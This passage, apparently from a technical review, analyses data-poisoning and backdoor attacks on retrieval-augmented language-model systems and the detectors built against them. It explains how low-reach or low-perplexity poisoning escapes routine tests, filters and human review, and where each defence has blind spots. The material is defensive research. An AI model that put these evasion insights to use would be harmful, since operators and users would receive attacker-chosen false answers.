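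Repeated runs are more common than confidence intervals, but the runs serve different purposes. Zou and colleagues repeated PoisonedRAG's main experiment ten times with ten new target questions each time, which covers 100 questions but doesn't measure how much the result varies when the questions stay the same. Chaudhari and colleagues ran each trigger name in *Phantom* three times, but only on queries containing the trigger. MemoryDojo tested whether the change in its agents' memory was statistically significant.

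When an attack changes a model's weights, repeating the training matters more than adding test questions, because testing a single compromised retriever on more questions only measures that retriever more precisely.

### The chance that a routine test meets the attack

An operator is in a weaker position than a researcher, because the operator doesn't know which queries are targets. Suppose an attack has a reach of r and the operator tests n queries drawn at random from real traffic. The probability that at least one of them is an affected query is

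1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If an attack affects 0.01% of queries, a test of 1,000 queries has a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them. In the other 90.5% of cases, the test would include none, and the operator would measure the same accuracy as before, apart from ordinary variation.

Repeating the test helps only if the queries are new. An operator who runs the same 1,000 queries every day for a month still has a 9.5% chance of including an affected one, assuming the attacker's targets stay the same. With 1,000 new queries each day, the chance after 30 days is 95%. If only the attacker knows and uses the trigger, a sample of other people's queries will never contain it.

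It is also much easier for a test to include an affected query than to detect the attack from average accuracy. The next table assumes, as before, that accuracy on affected queries falls from 80% to 3%, and that 3% of scores change for unrelated reasons.

| Reach | Queries for a 95% chance of including an affected one | Queries for 80% power to detect the fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5,000 |
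| 0.1% | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 40 million |

If an attack affects 0.1% of queries, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three of them. The operator would have to find these among about 600 answers that would be wrong even without the attack. Comparing the results with a run of the same queries from before the attack would narrow the search to about 90 answers whose scores changed. A person could read those in an afternoon and trace them to the documents used to generate them.

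Natural triggers can appear in many more ordinary questions. A random test of 100 TriviaQA questions has a 55% chance of including the everyday trigger word used in *Backdoor in the Loop*, and a test of 1,000 almost certainly includes it. But the resulting drop in the overall score is only 0.13 points, about a tenth of the standard error of a 1,000-question test at 80% accuracy.

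## What detectors find when clean accuracy looks normal, and what they cost

Detectors can catch an attack that leaves clean accuracy normal by looking for traces in the wording of the planted text, the language model's internal states, or the wrong answers that users report. But most of the documents and queries they examine are harmless, and false alarms can hurt ordinary users more than the attack does.

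### Perplexity and the kind of text an attacker plants

The simplest detector removes documents whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Published assessments of it conflict. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, cite PoisonedRAG for the view that perplexity filters and several other defences often work poorly or have high false positive rates. According to *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, however, even a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of 0.9 or more on existing attacks.

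AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

A detector with an AUC of 0.9 can still miss most poisoned documents or flag many harmless ones, depending on the threshold. If the scores of harmless and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless documents catches only about 30% of poisoned ones. Catching 90% of poisoned documents means also flagging about 30% of harmless ones. Two researchers could therefore test the same filter on the same attack and reach opposite conclusions, depending on how many false positives they accept.

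Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the poisoned text. PoisonedRAG has two versions, and Jiao and colleagues reproduced both. The black-box version uses passages that a language model wrote, so they read naturally. The white-box version starts from such passages and replaces some words to raise the retrieval score, which tends to produce odd word combinations.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the naturally written passages against a filter that removed the passage with the highest perplexity from each set of ten retrieved. Averaged over three language models and three question sets, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 18.9% without the filter and 20.1% with it. The filter seems to have removed mostly harmless passages. It worked much better against planted instructions to the language model, reducing their average success rate from 43.6% to 15.9%. Each PoisonedRAG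 passage in the test contained its content twice. This favoured the attacker, because a language model can easily predict the second copy from the first, which lowers the passage's perplexity.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, measured perplexity for several attacks on Natural Questions and also asked people to judge some of the documents.

| Type of document | Average perplexity | Share flagged by human readers |
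|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 28.4 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 14.7% |
| GASLITE | 38.6 | – |
| Joint-GCG | 156.3 | – |
| PoisonedRAG | 412.6 | 56.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' passages | 847.2 | 83.3% |

The figure for PoisonedRAG is so high that Qian probably tested a version with replaced words. GASLITE, an earlier attack that aims only to get its documents retrieved, already had perplexity close to that of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter would not have caught every existing attack.

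SilentRetrieval is a newer attack that plants one document per target question and keeps the document's perplexity below 50. A filter with that threshold caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG's documents but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. About 5% of ordinary passages also have a perplexity above 50, so the filter flagged SilentRetrieval's documents less than twice as often as harmless ones. Two detectors trained on examples caught 31.6% and 34.2% of SilentRetrieval's documents.

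### What human readers notice

In Qian's study, ten annotators with experience in language-processing research rated 600 documents, 150 of each type. They scored fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility and suspiciousness from 1 to 5. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness score was at least 4.

Readers may be able to tell SilentRetrieval's documents from ordinary ones, even though the gap between the two was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). With 150 documents of each type, the true gap could be from roughly zero to 14 percentage points. SilentRetrieval's documents also scored worse than ordinary ones on all four ratings, and Qian warns against treating the two as indistinguishable.

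The annotators rated whether a passage looked factual, not whether its claim was true. A reader who knew the subject or looked up the claim might reject a passage the annotators accepted. But an operator is unlikely to have experts read millions of documents. Human reviewers also flagged one ordinary passage in 14, so most of what they flagged in a collection that size would be harmless.

### A game that defines stealth

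*Through the Stealth Lens* gives stealth a definition that doesn't depend on how a document reads. Choudhary and colleagues describe a game with an attacker, a defender and an arbiter:

1. The arbiter picks a question and retrieves the top k passages from the clean collection.
2. The attacker adds a limited number of poisoned passages for that question, and the arbiter retrieves the top k again.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the question and both sets of passages, in random order.
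4. The defender guesses which set contains the poison.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The defender's advantage measures how much the result differs from that:

advantage = |P(defender wins) − 1/2|

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing time has an advantage above τ. With τ = 0, the attack is perfectly stealthy.

The definition of stealth covers every possible defender, so one successful defender disproves it, but a failed defender proves little. The game also makes the defender's task easier than an operator's, because the defender knows that exactly one of the two sets is poisoned and can compare them. An operator sees one set at a time, and that set is nearly always clean.

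This game doesn't measure clean accuracy, because the game covers only the question under attack. Black-box PoisonedRAG affected none of 1,000 ordinary answers. But in Choudhary and colleagues' tests on successful PoisonedRAG attacks against Mistral 7B, a defender identified the poisoned set 82% to 93% of the time on short-answer news questions.

### Influence on the answer

That defender relies on the argument that if one poisoned passage among ten makes the model give a false answer, it must have influenced the answer more than the other nine did. Writing the poisoned passage better would not remove this difference, because the attack cannot succeed without it.

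To estimate influence, Choudhary and colleagues average the model's attention over all its layers and attention heads, the units that compute it. For each passage, they find the α tokens (word pieces) that receive the most attention and add up the attention that all tokens of the answer give them. With α set to infinity, every token in the passage counts. Dividing by the total for all retrieved passages gives the passage's share:

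share(z) = 100 × score(z) / sum of the scores of all retrieved passages

In one example, a user asks how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Família have been completed. The correct answer was five at the time, but a poisoned passage led the model to answer three. Individual tokens in that passage, including the "3", received more attention than many of the unpoisoned passages did in total.

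The defender in the game picks the set whose shares have the higher variance. In games using attacks that had succeeded against an undefended system, it won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Its win rate ranged from 41% to 99% in individual tests.

The filter built on this idea sorts a single set of passages by attention. If the variance of their attention shares is above 26.2, it removes the passage with the largest share. It then recalculates and repeats until the variance is low enough or it has removed the assumed maximum number of poisoned passages. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold at the mean variance for clean news questions plus one standard deviation. For closed models such as GPT-4o, whose attention weights aren't available, they measured attention in Mistral 7B instead.

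Suppose one of ten passages receives 28% of the attention and the others 8% each. The average share is 10%, so

variance = (18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36

and the filter removes that passage. If nine passages have equal shares, the filter acts once the tenth receives slightly more than a quarter of all attention.

Choudhary and colleagues report accuracy up to about 20 percentage points higher than with earlier defences. The table gives averages over five language models, calculated from their results for a filter that counts every token. The attacked columns also average over two attacks, each with one poisoned passage among ten. "Keyword" is the stronger of two versions of Certified Robust RAG, an earlier defence that has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the words that enough answers share.

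| Question set | Clean: no defence | Clean: attention filter | Clean: Keyword | Attacked: no defence | Attacked: attention filter | Attacked: Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 61.4% | 57.7% | 56.0% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 66.0% | 61.4% | 55.8% | 41.3% | 59.0% | 53.6% |
| Natural Questions | 60.0% | 56.4% | 54.1% | 41.4% | 51.0% | 52.8% |

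With this fixed setting, the filter is clearly more accurate than Keyword under attack on only one of the three question sets. Choudhary and colleagues report a higher average for multiple-choice questions, 55.7%, but that figure matches the result of picking the best of three α values separately for each model and attack. An operator would have to choose one value in advance. The filter outperforms Keyword more consistently on clean questions. It also needs far less computation than Keyword, which runs the model once per passage and fails on questions that require combining several passages.

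The filter lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 to 4.6 points. In the test on 1,000 ordinary questions, PoisonedRAG could have changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so an operator who watched only that measure would prefer an unfiltered poisoned system to a filtered clean one.

Whether the filter raises overall accuracy depends on the share of queries under attack. If it adds g points on attacked queries and costs c points on clean ones, it breaks even when that share is

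r = c / (g + c)

On short-answer news questions, g is 17.7 and c is 4.6, so r is about 21%. It is about 28% on the other two question sets. Few attacks would reach that large a share of queries, so average accuracy alone doesn't justify the filter. An operator might still use it because one false answer chosen by an attacker can do more harm than several ordinary errors.

The setting of α can also affect clean accuracy considerably. In tests on Wikipedia passages, counting every token left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but counting only the five most-attended tokens lowered it by eight points on average. The largest drop was from 59% to 43%, with Mistral 7B on Natural Questions.

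Attacks that Choudhary and colleagues adapted to the filter still reached a success rate of up to 35%.

### Poisoned majorities and lone honest passages

The argument about influence assumes that only a minority of the retrieved passages are poisoned. In PoisonedRAG's standard set-up, all five can be poisoned. If they receive equal attention, each gets 20% and the variance is zero, so the filter does nothing.

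It can fail well before that point. Suppose a poisoned passage always receives 3.5 times as much attention as an honest one, as in the example above, and the system retrieves ten passages:

| Poisoned passages | Share of each poisoned passage | Share of each honest passage | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 8.0% | 36.0 |
| 5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 30.9 |
| 6 | 14.0% | 4.0% | 24.0 |
| 10 | 10.0% | – | 0 |

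Once six passages are poisoned, the variance falls below the threshold of 26.2, even though each poisoned passage still has 3.5 times the influence of a clean one. The exact number of passages needed depends on these invented figures. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that no defence can guarantee the right answer when most passages are poisoned, unless it has an outside source of truth.

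A more common problem is that the filter can remove a useful passage when there is no attack, because a passage can strongly influence the answer without being false. If only one of ten unpoisoned passages contains the answer, the model should rely on it heavily. That passage might well receive 28% of the attention, and the filter would then remove it.

Choudhary and colleagues therefore also assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer. This was often not true for Natural Questions in the 2025 benchmark. At the usual threshold, the filter removed a passage from 36% of clean sets on Natural Questions, compared with 9% to 11% on multiple-choice news questions. A shortage of supporting passages may explain part of this difference, though the question sets also differ in other ways.

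Across six tests, the filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets on average. Clean accuracy in the same tests fell by about five points, which is roughly one correct answer lost for every five sets that had a passage removed. The filter also reorders the passages it keeps, so some of the changed answers may have come from sets that kept all their passages.

The argument also covers only attacks that make the model state a particular answer. A passage that changes the tone of a response, or makes the model reveal private text, may not draw the model's attention to a few words. Choudhary and colleagues did not test such attacks.

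### Agreement among documents

GuardRAG is designed for attacks in which several poisoned documents support each other, which are the hardest for the attention filter. It retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. For each group of at least three documents, it then calculates

suspicion = relevance to the query × ln(group size + 1) × compactness

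where compactness is higher when the documents in the group lie close together. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. In an analysis of 900 attacked queries, Jiao and colleagues found that all retrieved poisoned documents fell into a single group in 862 cases.

A single poisoned document can't trigger this rule unless it is grouped with at least two others. The attention filter and GuardRAG therefore have roughly opposite blind spots. An operator worried about both kinds of attack might want to use both detectors, but the errors of both would then affect clean queries.

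Jiao and colleagues measure part of the harm to ordinary users with the clean filtering rate, the share of retrieved harmless documents that GuardRAG removes. The rate was between 0% and 10% under attack and 11.4% with no attack. This is probably because GuardRAG removes at most one group of documents per query. During an attack, that group usually contains the poison, but when there is no attack it can contain only harmless documents. Measuring false positives only during attacks will therefore tend to understate how many harmless documents ordinary users lose.

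Jiao and colleagues also tested clean collections in which several honest documents agree:

| Clean collection | Clean filtering rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 11.4% | 90% |
| Near-identical copies of correct passages added | 27.2% | 90% |
| Paraphrases of correct passages added | 35.6% | 72% |

Removing copies did no measurable harm because one copy of the information remained. Paraphrases passed the duplicate check but formed compact groups, much as coordinated poison does. GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 of ten documents per query, and accuracy was 18 points lower than with the original collection. Real collections often contain such paraphrases, for instance when several newspapers rewrite the same agency report.

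The 90% doesn't show that GuardRAG is harmless on the original collection, because the comparison includes no undefended system. GuardRAG removed an average of 0.8 documents per query there as part of suspicious groups. Each group has at least three documents, so at most 27% of queries can have lost any documents this way.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, also compare documents with each other but treat agreement as evidence of reliability. Their system has a language model answer the question from each document separately and discards documents that give no informative answer. Another model then estimates how strongly each pair of answers agrees or conflicts. RADAR labels each document reliable (y = 1) or unreliable (y = 0) so as to minimise

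E(y) = Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ|yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here Sᵢ is high when document i agrees with many others and ranks near the top of the search results. Fᵢ is high when document i contradicts documents that most others agree with. Mᵢⱼ is the agreement between documents i and j, so the last term penalises giving different labels to documents that agree.

If four documents agree completely and a fifth contradicts them all, the fifth has S = 0 and F = 1, and RADAR discards it. This is right if the fifth is poisoned. If the four are poisoned, or honest but out of date, RADAR removes the only correct document. GuardRAG would be more likely to remove the four, which is right if they are poisoned and wrong if they are independent honest reports. Both can remove the wrong documents because agreement alone doesn't show whether documents are poisoned, out of date or correct.

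RADAR also keeps its previous answer, because it is meant for web search, where the documents change from day to day. It updates its confidence in that answer by Bayes' rule:

new confidence = πL / [πL + (1 − π)(1 − L)]

where π is the earlier confidence and L is the average support from the new documents. With π = 0.9 and L = 0.2, the new confidence is 0.69. The old answer therefore keeps considerable weight when most of the new documents no longer support it. This protects the system against a sudden wave of poisoned pages, but it can also delay a correct update, such as the name of a newly elected president.

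### Signals inside the language model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, leave the retrieved documents alone and try to determine whether a response is poisoned. They record the model's internal states, also called activations, at the last token of the input, just before the answer begins. They collected these for correct answers and for answers in which an attack had succeeded, then trained a small neural network to place the two kinds far apart. Its training loss is

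loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + margin, 0)

where D is distance, a and p are examples of the same kind, and n is an example of the other kind. The loss is zero once n is farther from a than p is, by at least the margin. To classify a new response, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

The detector caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned responses across three question sets and five models. Its false positive rate was usually between 1% and 3% but reached 7.5% with one combination of retriever and model. It worked about equally well whether one or all five of the retrieved documents were poisoned, whereas the attention filter can fail when most of them are. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts also made little difference.

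These false positive rates cover only correct answers, however. An ordinary system also gives wrong answers that have nothing to do with poisoning, and the detector might confuse some of those with successful attacks. Suppose 80% of clean answers are correct and the detector flags 1% of them. If it also flagged 20% of the other answers, the false positive rate on all clean queries would be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%

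The 20% is hypothetical, but without a test on ordinary errors there is no way to rule it out.

The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which many operators of RAG systems don't have. It must be trained on examples of the attacks it should recognise, and Tan and colleagues suggest adding new ones when a new attack appears. The five models they used are now old, and the largest had 13 billion parameters, so the detection rates may not carry over to current models.

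### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned documents are rare. In Qian's largest test, there were 3,452 poisoned documents for a collection of 21 million passages, or about 160 per million. Suppose a detector scans a million documents with this share of poison, catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Number in the collection | Flagged |
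|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 160 | 144 |
| Harmless documents | 999,840 | 9,998 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,142 |

Only 144 of the 10,142 flagged documents (1.4%) are poisoned. Deleting every flagged document would remove about 69 harmless documents for each poisoned one. If staff checked each document first, at five minutes apiece, they would need about 845 hours.

Catching all 160 would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1.6%. Reducing false positives helps much more. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.014%, roughly one harmless document in 7,000.

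Many defences avoid scanning the whole collection and check only the documents retrieved for each query. But clean queries then bear the cost repeatedly. With a false positive rate of 1% per document, five retrieved documents and independent errors, the share of clean queries that lose at least one document is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

With ten documents it is 9.6%. Errors may not be independent in practice. A detector that mistakes technical language for poisoning could flag several documents for the same engineering question and none for most others. Fewer queries would then lose documents, but each affected query would lose more.

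Most of these queries would still get the right answer from the remaining documents. If about one in five lost its correct answer, as in the attention filter's tests, overall accuracy would fall by about one point.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors that examine responses. If one response in 1,000 is poisoned, and RevPRAG catches 98% of the poisoned responses and flags 1% of the others, about 9% of its flags would be correct. An operator might reasonably add a warning to flagged responses or run a slower check on them, but blocking them would withhold about ten harmless responses for each poisoned one.

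### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A detector can reduce false alarms by running only when there is reason to suspect an attack. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose RAGForensics, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It retrieves the top k documents for the question again, and a language model judges whether each one leads to the reported answer. RAGForensics removes the documents judged poisoned, retrieves replacements and repeats the process until it has k documents judged harmless.

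The report makes poison much easier to find. Suppose one in ten reported answers results from an attack, and each of those has one poisoned document among the five retrieved. Then 2% of the documents under examination are poisoned, compared with 0.016% in the whole collection. With the same detector as before,

share of flags that are correct = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

The detector is no better, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of documents. In practice, its false positive rate might be higher here, because clean documents retrieved for the same question are more likely to resemble the poisoned ones. An outdated page could also lead to the reported answer without an attack.

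Mistakes matter more in tracing than in filtering, because a filter that wrongly drops a document affects one answer, while wrongly deleting the document from the collection affects every later question that needs it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also try to identify reports in which the language model, not a poisoned document, caused the error.

Deleting a passage can harm clean queries even when a detector has correctly identified it as poisoned. Cui and Liu (2026) point out in *Needle-in-RAG* that an attacker may insert one short false claim into an otherwise accurate passage, and clean queries may rely on the rest. Their method, RAGCharacter, saves the exact text the language model received for each answer. After someone reports a wrong answer, it hides suspicious parts of the text one at a time and runs the model again. If the wrong answer disappears when a sentence is hidden, that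 sentence probably caused it, and the operator can remove it and keep the rest.

This test is less conclusive when several passages make the same false claim, because hiding one may leave the answer unchanged if another is enough to produce it. The saved record also matters because the collection may change before someone reports the error, and a new search could then return different documents.

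Both methods depend on a report or some other alarm, so they are least likely to catch an attack whose false answers seem plausible to users.
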